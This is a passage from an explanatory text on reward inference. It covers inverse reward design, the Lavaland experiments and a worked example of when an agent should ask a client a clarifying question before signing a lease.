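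Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. Under that measure, doubling every reward is a large error, although it changes no decision, and reversing a weak preference can be a small one. They also object that real data rarely determine a single reward, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. These are good objections, but their own measure ignores how strongly people feel, and their guarantees have to hold for every conceivable reward function. They accept that ruling out some reward functions might avoid the worst results, as long as the builder can be sure of keeping the true one.

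The theorems show that a good approximate model doesn't guarantee a good approximate goal, but in experiments it often gives one for simple tasks with ordinary biases. A builder can't rely on either result for a particular client, so the system also needs a way to act sensibly when its inference may be wrong.

### What Alice had in mind

Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for Alice's robot, deals with doubt by asking which situations a stated objective was meant for. Alice wrote her reward function for grass and dirt. The method assumes that she probably wrote something that works well there:

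P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ])

w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, and w* is the set that would express what she wants. φ is how much of each kind of ground the robot covers when it follows w̃ in the places she had in mind, and E is the average over the routes it might take. The better those routes are by her real standards, the more likely she was to write w̃. As before, β sets how reliable she is.

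Bayes' rule then turns what she wrote into probabilities for what she wants. Since the places she had in mind contained no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her function is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt but no evidence about lava. The robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was before she wrote anything, even if her function gives lava a definite score.

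The robot also has to use that uncertainty when it plans. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average worth is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will cross it whenever that is quicker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

best route = argmax over routes of [min over sampled w of w · φ(route)]

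They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The map Alice had in mind was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the map the robot faced was also 5% lava. A robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than one that took Alice's function literally. In another version, two sensors had always agreed on the original map, but on the new map lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the one using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised.

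In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. It still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's function used the measurements directly. All the methods did much worse when her function relied on a program that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary requests. A client who asks for "a quiet flat" is thinking of flats with windows, so her request is no evidence of how she would feel about a quiet, windowless storeroom. An agent who understands this wouldn't offer her the storeroom without asking first.

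A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss valuable things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The worst case for each route depends on what the robot compares it with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing it with typical behaviour on the original map, but they warn that the best comparison probably depends on the situation. The method also fails if the true reward isn't among the possibilities it includes, and they tested it only with simulated designers. They expected asking the designer questions to be the key to doing better.

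### Should the agent sign the lease?

The flat-hunter from the opening section shows when a question is worth asking. She has told the agent "I want somewhere quiet", and he can now sign a lease on a quiet flat for her. Signing gains 10 if her goal is quiet and loses 40 if it is low rent. If p is the probability that her goal is quiet, signing is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

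| How the agent thinks clients talk | Probability that she wants quiet | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| They speak plainly | 0.89 | +4.4 |
| Half of those who want low rent ask for quiet | 0.62 | −9.2 |
| Either of these, equally likely beforehand | 0.73 | −3.6 |

The combined probability is a little below the midpoint of the other two. Her remark is more common if clients are shy about money, so hearing it raises the weight on that assumption from 0.50 to 0.59.

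If declining the flat is worth 0, the agent shouldn't sign yet. But suppose he can settle the matter by asking her, at a loss of 1 for the time and annoyance. With probability 0.73 he learns that she wants quiet and signs, gaining 10, and otherwise he declines. Asking is worth about 6.3. This value measures how much the answer improves his decision, not how much information he gains. Even if he were sure that clients speak plainly, asking would be worth 7.9, compared with 4.4 for signing at once. He should skip the question only if p, the probability that she wants quiet, is above 0.975 or below 0.1.

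An agent who plans for the worst speaker model would refuse to sign without asking, however unlikely he thought clients were to be shy. An agent who averages over the models would prefer signing to declining as long as he had given shyness a weight below 25% before she spoke. The zero point matters here too. If she has to leave her current home on Friday, declining might be worth −20, and signing would then be better than declining. Asking would still be best, at about +0.8.

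Few questions settle what someone's goal is, though. Suppose he asks, "Is money your main worry?" and 90% of clients who want quiet say no, but so do half of those who want low rent. If declining is again worth 0, asking is worth only about +0.1. If those who were shy the first time are shy again, so that 80% of clients who want low rent say no, he shouldn't sign, whatever she answers, and asking gains him nothing.

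The calculation also assumes that she has one of two settled goals, that each was equally likely before she spoke, that he knows what a good or bad lease is worth to her, and that his question doesn't change what she wants. Above all, it assumes that the true speaker model is among those he considers. If it isn't, his models can agree on the wrong action. Suppose a bad lease would lose only 10. Signing would then be worth +7.8 if clients speak plainly and +2.3 if half of those who want low rent ask for quiet, so he might feel safe signing without asking. But if every client who wants low rent asks for quiet, the probability that she wants quiet is only 0.44, and signing is worth −1.1.

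He can reduce this risk by adding a speaker model in which her remark is no evidence of her goal, and he can sometimes tell from his records that a model is missing. Both of his original models assume that 80% of clients who want quiet ask for it, and that fewer of the others do. Neither can fit an agency where 90% of clients ask for quiet, whatever mix of goals they have. But if 70% ask for quiet, both models can fit, and he would have no warning that a third one was true.
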